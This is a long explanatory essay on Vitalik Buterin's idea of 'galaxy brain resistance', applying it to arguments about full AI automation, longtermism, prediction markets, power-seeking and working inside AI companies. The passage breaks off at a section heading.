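# Galaxy brain resistance: Vitalik Buterin on reasoning that can justify anything

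## A test for arguments that could support any conclusion

Styles of argument can be judged by their galaxy brain resistance, which is how hard it is to abuse them to defend a conclusion the speaker had already chosen for other reasons. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin's essay *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025). Buterin thinks arguments with very little resistance are common in technology, AI, finance and politics, and he draws his examples from these fields.

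Buterin is a programmer who created Ethereum at 19 and has since become known for essays on technology and the future (Roberts, 2023). Ethereum is the second-biggest blockchain, after Bitcoin. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator.

"Galaxy brain" began as a picture joke. Dictionary.com's *expanding brain meme* traces it to a Reddit forum in January 2017, where someone paired four images of an increasingly large, bright brain with the words "who", "whom", "whom'st" and "whomst'd". The brightest brain goes with the silliest idea, so Wiktionary's *galaxy-brain* lists the adjective as sarcastic slang for something that looks profound but is absurd.

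Some of Buterin's examples, and most of the older ideas that his own resembles, come from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists try to reason better. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of their best-known writers, recalls in *The Craft And The Codex* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that the community started from the idea of rationality as a martial art, a set of skills that people could train. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Members of both work on AI safety.

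### What the standard measures

Buterin compares galaxy brain resistance with falsifiability in science: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." The two are similar in spirit, but falsifiability is a property of a claim, while resistance is a property of the way somebody argues for it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it. A falsifiable claim can still be supported by an argument with little resistance. Suppose someone selling a new cryptocurrency token points to an industry worth $100 billion a year, assumes the project will win one per cent of it, and concludes that the token is cheap. The forecast is falsifiable, since anyone can look up the price in two years. But the seller of any other token can make the same pitch by naming a different industry, so the pitch has almost no resistance.

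Resistance also comes in degrees. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a discussion among rationalists, compared knowledge of cognitive biases with knowledge of mathematics. Someone who has studied biases can accuse any opponent of one that looks relevant, whether or not the accusation is true. The commenter thought mathematics might be misused in the same way but struggled to imagine how.

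Buterin attributes the popularity of weak styles of argument to rationalization, in which people reach a conclusion from self-interest or emotion and then build arguments for it. A token seller, for example, already holds the token, and the arguments ease the seller's conscience and help recruit clever people whom a plain appeal to greed would have put off.

### Why such an argument should change few minds

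Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Treat the fact that someone offers an argument as a piece of evidence about a proposal:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of hearing it if the proposal is good ÷ chance of hearing it if the proposal is bad)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one proposal in five is good, so the odds start at 1 to 4. If people offer the argument for 90 per cent of good proposals and 80 per cent of bad ones, the ratio is 1.125, and the chance that this proposal is good rises from 20 to 22 per cent. If people could offer it for only 10 per cent of the bad ones, the ratio would be 9 and the chance would rise to 69 per cent. Alexander describes the extreme case in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, where false arguments sound just as convincing as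 true ones, so convincingness is no evidence either way.

A listener should apply this discount to the fact that an argument exists, but not to any premise they can check without trusting the speaker. If official statistics confirm that the industry turns over $100 billion, the figure deserves as much weight as it would from anyone else. But a speaker with a conclusion to defend chooses which true facts to mention, so a listener who has verified five favourable ones still needs to look for those the speaker left out.

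In Buterin's opening example from politics, an imagined speaker wants to eliminate a minority and presents this as a one-time harm. If it adds half a percentage point to economic growth, then in 500 years the country will be about 12 times as wealthy as it would otherwise have been, because 1.005⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 12.1. The arithmetic is correct, but the same calculation could be used to excuse any atrocity that somebody said would raise growth.

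Nearly all of the twelvefold gain comes from assumptions that cost the speaker nothing. Let the extra growth last 25 years instead of 500, and the country ends up 13 per cent richer. Keep the 500 years but make the boost a tenth of a point, and the factor falls to 1.65; a full point gives 145. Nobody can measure so small an effect over so long a period, which leaves the speaker free to pick. An opponent is just as free. Suppose that the atrocity destroys skills and trust and so lowers growth by half a point: the country then finishes with about a twelfth of the wealth it would have had. The sum favours the crime or condemns it according to the sign of a number that nobody knows. (Longtermist arguments, which give effects on the far future great weight in decisions now, run into the same difficulty in more respectable company.)

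A listener can reasonably reject a conclusion before finding the faulty premise. As *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains, someone who hears a valid argument for a claim they believe is false can conclude instead that at least one premise is false. Most people are far more certain that massacre is wrong than that a speaker can add up the wealth of the next five centuries and weigh it against the lives of people now.

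### Words that stretch

Vague terms lower an argument's galaxy brain resistance. Buterin's example is a ban defended by appeal to "the moral fabric of society". Nobody can measure how much a given film or private habit damages the moral fabric, so a speaker who finds something distasteful can always claim that it does. Supporters of a ban on lead in petrol, by contrast, can say who suffers and measure the lead in children's blood, and they would have to admit a mistake if the ban made no difference to those levels.

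Still, a vague term can refer to something real. The loss of trust between neighbours is a harm that builds slowly and has no single victim, and a rule that counted only measurable injuries would miss it. It seems fair to ask people who invoke the moral fabric what they would expect to see if it were in good condition, since someone who can't answer probably started from distaste.

Buterin applied the lesson to his own choice of words. His *Low-risk defi can be for Ethereum what search was for Google* (2025) argued that a safer part of defi (decentralised finance, which runs on blockchains) should provide Ethereum's main income. He called it "low-risk defi" rather than "good defi" because any promoter can find some sense in which a product is good, but a product that wipes out its users' savings in a week was clearly not low-risk.

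The post also lists what the category contains: payments and savings, well-understood tools such as synthetic assets (tokens that track the price of something else) and fully collateralised lending, and exchange between these. This list probably rules out more than the word "low-risk" does. Anchor, a savings scheme on the Terra blockchain, attracted depositors with a yield of nearly 20 per cent on a supposedly stable coin until the coin collapsed in May 2022. Its promoters presented it as safe, but they could not have claimed that the coin was fully collateralised, because it had no collateral.

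The post's argument about defi is weaker. Buterin grants that defi has tail risks, meaning rare but ruinous losses, but asserts that for many people the tail risks of traditional finance are now greater. He gives no figures to support this, and as a co-founder of Ethereum he has an obvious reason to favor that conclusion.

People who defend riskier products sometimes argue that gambling is the only chance a person of modest means will ever get to move up. Buterin answers with an example in which someone with $200,000 bets $100,000 on a fair coin flip, and each doubling of wealth counts as a rise of one social class. A win leaves the gambler with $300,000, a rise of log₂(1.5), or 0.58 of a class, while a loss leaves $100,000, a fall of one class. On average, the gambler's money stays the same but they fall by a fifth of a class. To break even in class, they would have to win about 63 per cent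 of the time.

The result depends on the scale. The flip could be sensible for someone who needs $300,000 for an operation and has no use for a smaller sum. But Buterin states his scale in advance, and it leads to the same answer for every such bet. A gambler who rejects it has to propose and defend another, which is harder than saying that risk creates opportunity.

### Prediction markets, a test of Buterin's own side

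Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs, so the price serves as a forecast. Buterin supports these markets and has invested in one of the largest, Polymarket. A critic could use his standard against him and say that the talk of better forecasts is a rationalization for a gambling business. Buterin's defence is that people were making the case for prediction markets long before anyone stood to get rich from them, so it cannot have begun as an excuse.

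The history supports him on the dates. In *Idea Futures*, a web page he first put up in 1996, the economist Robin Hanson dates his own version of the idea to the autumn of 1988 and credits earlier authors with similar ones. Betting was then illegal in most of the world, and the leading site, in which Hanson declared no stake, had about 1,500 players using play money. In *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets*, Morrow describes three economists in Iowa City complaining over lunch in 1988 that the polls had failed in a primary election. They set up a market with about 200 traders and a limit of $500 each, and its forecast of Michael Dukakis's share of the presidential vote that year was off by 0.2 percentage points.

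Early advocates who did not profit could still have had other motives. Truthdig's *What Are the Chances* places Hanson's 1991 proposal within a libertarian and futurist milieu, whose members had political reasons to welcome markets in new places. A more serious problem for the defence is that today's markets differ from what the early advocates argued for. In 2008 nineteen economists, including Hanson and the three from Iowa, urged regulators to free prediction markets. Morrow reports that they had in mind a cap of perhaps $2,000 a year on each person's stakes and, presumably, no contracts on sport. By June 2026 sport made up about 84 per cent of a month's trading on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, according to the research firm TickerTracker. Kalshi's own dashboard, which leaves out bets that combine several outcomes, puts it at about half. "This is not the future any of us were hoping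 for," said Justin Wolfers, one of the nineteen.

So the argument's age is a good defense of the 2008 proposal, but a much weaker one for a business that has borrowed the proposal's reasons and earns its money from football and basketball. The people giving those reasons have also changed. The Nation (2026) quotes Kalshi's head, Mansour, praising his company as a new way of engaging with information, and he profits if others agree.

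Eric Zitzewitz, another of the nineteen, replies that the entertaining markets draw attention to the informative ones, and other economists add that the money the entertaining markets bring in makes prices more accurate. On its own, this argument would justify any bet that enough people enjoy, but it can be tested. If it is right, forecasts of inflation or company earnings should have improved as money from sports betting arrived.

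Buterin has grown uneasy about prediction markets. In February 2026, he wrote that they were drifting towards sports and short-term price bets that lack "societal information value", according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). He had taken part in a $45 million funding round for Polymarket, so the criticism went against his own financial interest and is hard to read as a rationalization, though he also proposed a different sort of prediction market that would help people hedge their living costs.

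### Older ideas nearby

Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), an earlier rationalist essay on a related problem, recommends attacking an argument by showing that it also proves something obviously false. For example, if nobody should be an atheist because nobody can disprove God, then nobody should disbelieve in Bigfoot for the same reason. This method tests a single argument by applying its reasoning to another case. Buterin instead asks how easily a motivated speaker could have made a similar argument for a different conclusion.

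The growth sum shows why the difference matters. Its author can escape the charge of proving too much by insisting that only this minority holds growth back and that no other atrocity would help. That reply works logically, but the new premise is as easy to assert as the old one, and someone else could assert it about another minority, so the style of argument is no more resistant than before. Readers of Alexander's post pointed out that the method shows an argument has a flaw without showing where it is, and that a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails. Both limits also apply to Buterin's approach.

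A "fully general counterargument" is a reply that someone can use to dismiss any argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to found the rationalist community, warned about it in an April 2007 post on the dangers of learning about bias. He had told an acquaintance that clever people often use their skill in argument to protect what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man dismissed him as a sophisticated arguer without pointing to a single flaw. Buterin is mostly concerned with people who defend conclusions this way rather than reject them, but the fault is much the same.

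"Epistemic learned helplessness" is a policy for listeners. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott, 2013), the original version of Alexander's essay, responds to a friend's complaint that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander had once read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and so on through several rounds. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were as persuasive as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that in such fields he should ignore arguments and side with the professors.

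That sampling comes close to measuring galaxy brain resistance directly, since a style of argument that yields several incompatible but equally compelling histories has hardly any. Alexander drew a conclusion about his own competence, though, while Buterin draws one about the style. Alexander's remedy also gives up more than Buterin's, which lets a listener keep trusting more resistant styles of argument. Alexander concedes that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

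### Motives, and a charge that fits anything

Buterin's talk of rationalization invites the reply that a speaker's motives do not make an argument wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) develops this reply. Anyone can find a bias on either side of any question. Supporters of moon colonies can be accused of having grown up on science fiction, and opponents of being Luddites. A personal stake can also improve judgement. If King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, the Jew has far more at stake, but it would be a bad mistake to discount his argument for that reason.

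This rules out inferring that a claim is false because the speaker wanted it to be true. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on that inference. An argument with a ratio near 1 leaves listeners with the opinion they had before, which may well have been favourable. The definition also doesn't require knowing which cause the speaker favours, since one can ask how easily the same style of argument could have served the opposite cause. Buterin also treats the arguments in his examples as rationalizations, and for that he needs evidence about the speakers. Alexander accepts such evidence when it is surprising, when someone can put a number on it, or when a less biased source is available. For example, it is worth knowing that a drug's manufacturer ran the drug's trial. He thinks suspicion of bias is most useful when people direct it at themselves, because they know their own temptations and can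 read the other side.

A harder objection to answer is that calling an argument "galaxy-brained" is itself a fully general counterargument. The phrase is insulting, quick to say, and applicable to any chain of reasoning that a listener finds too long. Anyone who uses it ought therefore to produce a rival argument in the same style, with about equally plausible premises and an opposite or absurd conclusion. This takes a minute for the growth sum, but it can't be done for the case that smoking causes lung cancer, because the rival argument would need its own decades of patient records supporting the opposite conclusion.

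Even this leaves room for abuse, since the accuser decides how broadly to describe the style. If the growth sum is described as "weighing costs against benefits", it shares a style with every sensible decision about vaccines or flood defences, and they all look suspect. A narrow enough description fits no other argument, so there is no rival argument that could discredit the sum. Buterin's definition does not settle how broad the description should be. "A tiny, unmeasurable effect multiplied over centuries" seems about right for the growth sum, because it identifies the part that lets the speaker choose the answer, but finding that part requires examining the argument in the ordinary way.

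## Arguments from inevitability and from long-term benefit

Inevitabilism is the step from "this will happen anyway" to "so we should bring it about sooner". Buterin takes his example from Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Their argument has six steps:

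1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose.
2. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
3. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage, because a tool that only helps workers still needs a worker.
4. So somebody will automate nearly all jobs.
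5. The benefits of this will probably far exceed the costs.
6. So people should hasten it.

### Why full automation might be inevitable

The best evidence for a fixed order of invention is how often people invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, so the world would have had a telephone at about the same date without Bell.

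These cases show that a single inventor is often replaceable. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if all the likely inventors held back, since Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone.

To cover that possibility, Barnett and colleagues cite failed attempts at control. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They argue that nuclear power is a poor counterexample because countries that reject it can burn coal or gas, while nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. They concede that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but add that it would take decades to give anyone an edge and has been feasible for only about a generation.

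The essay argues for replacing workers instead of assisting them because output is then no longer limited by the number of workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still only be in one room, while a company that builds robots able to clean unaided can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms with no cleaners. This is probably the strongest part of the essay, since any firm that removes the human bottleneck can undercut firms that keep it. The argument is weaker for work where customers want a person or the law requires one.

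Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, published *Technocalvinism* on the Cosmos Institute's blog on 28 October 2025, ten days before Buterin's essay. It is a point-by-point rebuttal of the inevitability argument. Buterin reviewed a draft and suggested one of its arguments, so the two essays are not independent. Drago names the doctrine after John Calvin's belief that God decides who is saved before they are born. As counterexamples, he points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

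Those examples weaken the theory only slightly, because Barnett and colleagues claim a fixed course "to a first approximation" and wheels did eventually reach Mexico. Renewable energy is a stronger counterexample. Governments and investors paid for solar power while it was still uncompetitive, and the price fell as manufacturers made more of it. Barnett and colleagues count energy as an easy case because it has substitutes. But, as Drago says, fossil fuels had no good substitute until people set out to make one.

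He also objects that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If a society abandons a technology, a believer can say that the technology was not decisive. Barnett and colleagues partly avoid this objection by naming full automation in advance as decisive. But they give no date for it, so no amount of delay would count against their prediction.

### From "will" to "should"

If full automation is coming whatever Mechanize does, its benefits and harms are coming too, so the fact that they will come is no reason to hasten or delay it. The decision then depends on the effects of having automation earlier. Some people would live long enough to receive a cure they would otherwise have missed, but everyone would have less time to prepare. An argument for hastening automation has to show that the gain outweighs the loss, and inevitability has no bearing on that.

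Barnett and colleagues also argue separately that automation is desirable, citing material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. But they give this argument only two short paragraphs at the end of a long essay. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of their case for inevitability but dismisses the argument for desirability as a list of possibilities with no evidence.

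As evidence on the other side, Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett, one of the founders, put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and would continue to. Drago replies that governments have reason to look after people whose work they need, and that in most states that depend on oil revenue, the rulers profit while the public suffers. This dispute matters far more to whether anyone should speed up automation than the history of the telephone does, though neither side can settle it from past cases.

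The inevitability half of the argument also has very little galaxy brain resistance. Cheap kits for engineering dangerous viruses may be coming too, for similar reasons, since the underlying science keeps advancing and some army will want them, but nobody concludes that a startup should try to make them arrive sooner.

The essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago sees a contradiction here, as in Marx writing a pamphlet to bring about a revolution he thought certain. Strictly there isn't one, because a person can affect when something happens without affecting whether it happens. But if engineers who join can bring the date forward, those who refuse can push it back. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology, so even on their own account an engineer has a real choice about timing.

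Barnett emphasized the benefits of faster AI when he replied to other critics of the essay. He argued that it would save lives through medical breakthroughs, and that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the chance of a violent takeover by machines. This is a better argument than inevitabilism because a critic can dispute both parts of it.

### Would anyone else step in?

Buterin's own first reply is that inevitabilists assume a market in which someone else takes your place as soon as you leave. That may be roughly true of taxi driving, but a few people and companies account for much of the progress in AI, so he expects that progress would slow appreciably if one of them stopped. Drago adds that money does not reliably buy replacements, citing a researcher who refused a billion dollars from Meta, which reportedly had to add another half a billion.

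How far other developers trail the leaders gives a rough way to check this. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores at the frontier. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

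The length of the delay depends on what one measures. Barry finds a longer delay for hacking and other cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

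If every leading company stopped and the companies behind them kept up their pace, progress at the frontier would therefore be delayed by three or four months on the general measures, and perhaps twice that on the stricter ones. The delay would be longer if the followers depend on the leaders for ideas to copy. If only one leader stopped, the delay would probably be shorter, since its closest rivals would carry on. The evidence thus supports Buterin's rejection of the claim that nobody's choice makes any difference, but gives less support to his expectation that one company's exit would slow progress appreciably.

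Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has acted as though stopping on its own would be futile or too expensive. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as The Next Web notes in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

### Whether one choice moves others

Buterin also argues that people decide partly by watching one another. A company that holds back sets an example that may make a later stand easier, even if nobody follows at once.

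Events in September 2026 came close to testing this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to pace their development. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at ten in the morning, Elon Musk endorsed it about an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed at seven.

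Someone who believed that competition was unstoppable would not have predicted what happened that day. But the four men may have been responding to the same political pressure more than to one another. Midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

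Endorsing a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call would look like an attempt to capture the regulators. That is a fair test, whatever his motives. If the companies slow down only when a law also binds their rivals, then Buterin is right that they influence one another, but they do so through a collective agreement rather than one company's example.

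Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Since a Chinese model leads Raschka's comparison of open-weight models, the lag figures suggest that this lead is a matter of months. Amodei's argument has the same form as inevitabilism ("if we don't, they will"), but it depends on a lead that other people can measure. He uses it to limit the size of a slowdown, whereas Mechanize uses inevitability to argue for speed.

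### More than two options

Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to speed up full automation or wait for others to start it. Buterin answers that Mechanize could instead build partial automation that keeps people involved, which would lengthen the period in which humans and AI together outperform AI alone. That would give everyone more time to prepare for AI that needs no human help.

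Drago's candidates include models that each serve one person and learn from that person's knowledge, cheap models that small groups run on their own computers, and powerful tools for narrow fields, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The argument Buterin suggested to him is about learning curves. Solar panels became cheap because makers learned from each round of production, and tools that assist people could improve in the same way if enough people buy them early.

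The cleaning robots remain a problem for this plan, because if removing the human always ends up cheaper, assistance is only a temporary stage. But Buterin only needs the stage to be worth prolonging, and a company can affect how long it lasts even if it can't make it permanent. Drago sells one of the alternatives he recommends, so his optimism about the market deserves as much skepticism as Mechanize's.

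### Forty thousand imaginary lives

Buterin takes the longtermist concern for the far future seriously, and there are good reasons for it. A person born in 2300 will feel pain as keenly as anyone alive today but cannot vote on decisions made now. People alive today also owe a great deal to ancestors who planted forests and built sewers that they did not live to enjoy.

The numbers then get large very quickly. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, and 8 billion people live in each century, the future holds

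5,000,000 centuries × 8,000,000,000 people = 4 × 10¹⁶ lives.

By this reasoning, an action that raises humanity's chance of surviving to reach this future by one in a trillion is worth 40,000 lives, which is more than most charities can claim to save.

Nobody can observe a change of one in a trillion, though, and people can tell a story in which it is good or one in which it is bad. For example, a donation might pay for a young biologist's training. She might go on to stop a pandemic that would have ended civilisation, or her published work might help somebody start one. If the two outcomes are equally likely and equally large, the donation's expected value to the far future is zero. If the donor is 51 per cent sure that the good story is the right one, the expected value is (0.51 − 0.49) × 40,000, or 800 lives. At 49 per cent it is minus 800, so a shift in confidence too small for people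 to notice in themselves changes the estimate by 1,600 lives.

Buterin argues that claims about distant benefits escape the feedback that usually shows people when an ordinary plan has gone wrong, and he sees the effects in politics and finance. Politicians promise long-run gains from "bridges to nowhere", expensive projects that hardly anyone turns out to need. Investors also give more weight to distant promises when interest rates are low. A payment of $1,000 due in 50 years is worth $87 today at a rate of 5 per cent and $608 at 1 per cent. The lower rate makes the promised payment seven times as valuable without making it any more likely to arrive, and Buterin connects periods of low rates with bubbles built on stories about the future.

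The difficulty is greater than either example suggests. An official can count the cars on a bridge a few years after it opens, and a bubble eventually bursts, but someone who is wrong about the next 500 million years will get no such correction.

### What longtermists say

Longtermist philosophers discussed this problem before Buterin wrote, so what follows bears on his complaint without being a reply to it. (*[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance*, which brought his essay to the rationalist forum LessWrong, summarises it and offers no longtermist defence.)

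Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argue that we can predict that some effects will last without forecasting the centuries in between. Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent. One of their examples of reducing this risk is the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Astronomers know roughly how often large ones strike and can count how many they have found.

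This is a good answer for asteroids, because the sign of the effect is fairly clear and the probability can be estimated from craters and telescope observations. It does not help the donor with the biologist, and much longtermist work lies somewhere between these two cases.

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) addressed the feedback problem more directly by modelling how the predictable effect of an action fades with time. Tarsney found that the case for longtermism holds up well if people simply maximise expected value and do not mind acting on minuscule chances of enormous payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, the case depends heavily on those chances. This is close to a concession, since minuscule chances are the easiest thing for a motivated speaker to invent.

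### Asking for a track record

Buterin's remedy is to prefer actions of a kind that has a long record of delivering the long-term benefit claimed for it, and to avoid actions whose gains are speculative but whose harms are well known. Vaccination and basic schooling easily pass this test. The imagined massacre for the sake of economic growth fails because it would trade certain deaths for uncertain gains.

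In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly advises people facing deep uncertainty to do things they can be fairly confident are good, keep their options open and learn more. So the rule separates Buterin from longtermists less sharply than the 40,000 lives might suggest, though it does separate both from someone who multiplies a guess by 10¹⁶.

The weak point is the word "kind", because a motivated speaker can choose a category whose record supports their case. Mechanize can say that wages have risen through two centuries of automation. But Barnett's own article on wages explains that this record may not apply, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people others to move to.

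The rule is least useful when the danger is new. Nobody has a record of preventing disaster from machines more capable than people, because nobody has faced such machines before. People who applied the rule strictly would leave any unprecedented risk alone until it had done enough damage to provide data, and no data would follow extinction. But it is also easy to claim that "we live in unprecedented times", as promoters of internet shares did in 1999 to explain why their companies did not need profits.

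Much of the argument about AI, at least, doesn't depend on the far future. Suppose, generously to Barnett, that advanced AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a three-month delay would mean 15 million more deaths. If the same AI might instead kill all 8 billion people now living, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Counting future generations would only strengthen the case for delay. The two sides disagree about whether a few months of preparation would lower the risk by that much, and Barnett thinks that even a pause would barely change it.

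No track record settles that question, but some of the proposed preparations have worked in other industries. Outside inspectors have made aircraft and medicines safer for decades, and the September proposals included independent evaluators working inside AI companies. If those evaluators find dangerous faults that the companies missed, people will know within a year or two.

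## Seeking power, working inside AI companies, and the pull of incentives

Someone with no track record may say that they need to gather money, influence or a technical lead now so that they can do good with it when a decisive moment comes. Buterin objects that until that moment the altruist and the egoist do the same things. Both raise funds, hire able people, court officials and try to stay ahead of their rivals. An egoist is also about as likely as an altruist to claim good intentions, so the claim is almost no evidence of altruism.

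An altruist who seeks power can give observers evidence of her motives by doing something an egoist would be reluctant to do. A founder might give an independent board the power to dismiss her, or sign away most of her shares on a fixed date. An egoist could do the same, but only by giving up power or wealth he wants to keep. Observers can therefore learn more from what a power-seeker has already given up than from what she says the power is for.

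### Whether a sincere person should seek power

That argument is about what outsiders can infer, and it doesn't show that a sincere person should avoid power. If all scrupulous people avoided it, only unscrupulous people would have power. A sincere person also knows more about her own intentions than outsiders do.

But her rivals may be just as sincere. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a critic's notes on AI companies, Samin says that dozens of people help make Anthropic's models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are wrong. Either way, employees of each rival can make the same argument for their own company, and together they produce a race few of them wanted.

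She may also change. Effective altruists call this value drift, and its cost is easy to work out for money. Suppose a group's wealth grows by 7 per cent a year while 10 per cent of its members leave the cause each year, taking their share with them. After ten years the money still devoted to the cause is

1.07¹⁰ × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 1.97 × 0.35 ≈ 0.69

of what it was at the start. Judged by what the group values today, waiting has lost almost a third.

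Both rates appear in a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum by a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The researcher still favoured investing first and giving later, taking 10 per cent as the typical rate for individuals but assuming only 2 per cent for a strongly committed investor who ties the money up legally. At 2 per cent the result is 1.61 instead of 0.69, and the break-even rate is about 6.5 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on a rate that people have measured only roughly.

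*Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* gives the best-known count, which covers 38 of the author's acquaintances over five years. Of the 16 who gave about half their income, or organised their lives around the cause to a similar degree, nine stayed at that level. Of the 22 who gave about a tenth, eight did. Those are annual losses of 11 and 18 per cent. But the author later estimated that about three-quarters of those who left the top group had only moved down to the lower one, so perhaps two of the 16 gave up altogether. A reader added that about three-quarters of the 17 founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism were still highly dedicated after six and a half years, a loss of roughly 4 per cent a year.

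In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) reviewed further samples and lowered his estimate of the drift rate for highly engaged people. He also expects the rate to fall the longer someone has been involved, so a constant 10 per cent is probably too high for a committed person.

The 10 per cent drop-out rate is the share of savers who leave each year, not a yearly decline in each person's belief. In a group of 1,000 savers, about 349 would remain after a decade, each with nearly twice the money. A single saver therefore has about a one in three chance of giving nearly double and a two in three chance of giving nothing. She can't easily predict which, because most of the people in the five-year count who drifted had been very confident that they wouldn't. Not every departure is a corruption, since some people leave a cause because they have learned something.

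Savers can also guard against a later change of heart by putting their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities. Someone who runs a ministry or an AI company can't commit their future use of power in the same way, and holding such a position may change people faster than saving does. None of these counts tracked people who had gained power, so they may understate the danger that matters most here.

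### Staying inside to prevent something worse

Working from within means joining an organisation one thinks is on a harmful course in order to improve it. The argument for doing so is a smaller-scale version of the argument for seeking power, and it has little galaxy brain resistance because it can justify working for almost any employer. The harm an insider prevents is usually invisible, and nobody can check the claim that a worse person would have taken the job.

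Buterin draws a comparison with the economists who managed Russia's finances when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He quotes the Financial Times' *How Putin's technocrats saved the economy to fight a war they opposed*, which reports that Putin's economic advisers gave him a 39-page presentation a month before the invasion. They warned that harsh sanctions could cut GDP by 30 per cent in dollar terms within two years, but could not bring themselves to tell him that he was risking a geopolitical disaster.

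Lyutova (2022), in *The banker's dilemma*, reports that fewer than 50 of the Russian central bank's almost 50,000 employees resigned in the first four months of the war. The economist Konstantin Sonin told a former colleague, the bank's first deputy governor Ksenia Yudaeva, that staying amounted to supporting the invasion. She answered that if she or the bank's head, Elvira Nabiullina, left, the job would go to Sergey Glazyev, an advocate of price freezes and a fixed exchange rate, and millions of ordinary Russians would suffer.

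Yudaeva had a point. The bank raised its interest rate to 20 per cent and prevented a run on the banks, and the economist Ruben Enikolopov said its staff had saved the banking system. Sonin argued that a working banking system also helped the state to fight. Nabiullina had predicted her own rationalization in a television interview eight years earlier. She said that if the government put pressure on her in hard times, she would not resist, but would convince herself that her decisions were what the economy needed.

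The comparison with AI companies is weak in several places. Russian officials may not have been free to resign. The Hill's *Putin ordered Russian central banker to stay on job* relays a Bloomberg report that Nabiullina tried to resign and that the Kremlin would have seen it as a betrayal, although eight current and former employees of the bank told Lyutova that they didn't believe the story. An AI researcher can resign and find other well-paid work. Russians also needed a stable currency whoever governed them, while the main product of a frontier AI company is what the worried insider fears. Both differences make the researcher's position harder to defend than the banker's. A third difference favors the researcher, who works directly on the systems that might do the damage and could make them safer, while the bankers had no say over the war.

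### Carlsmith's case for going in

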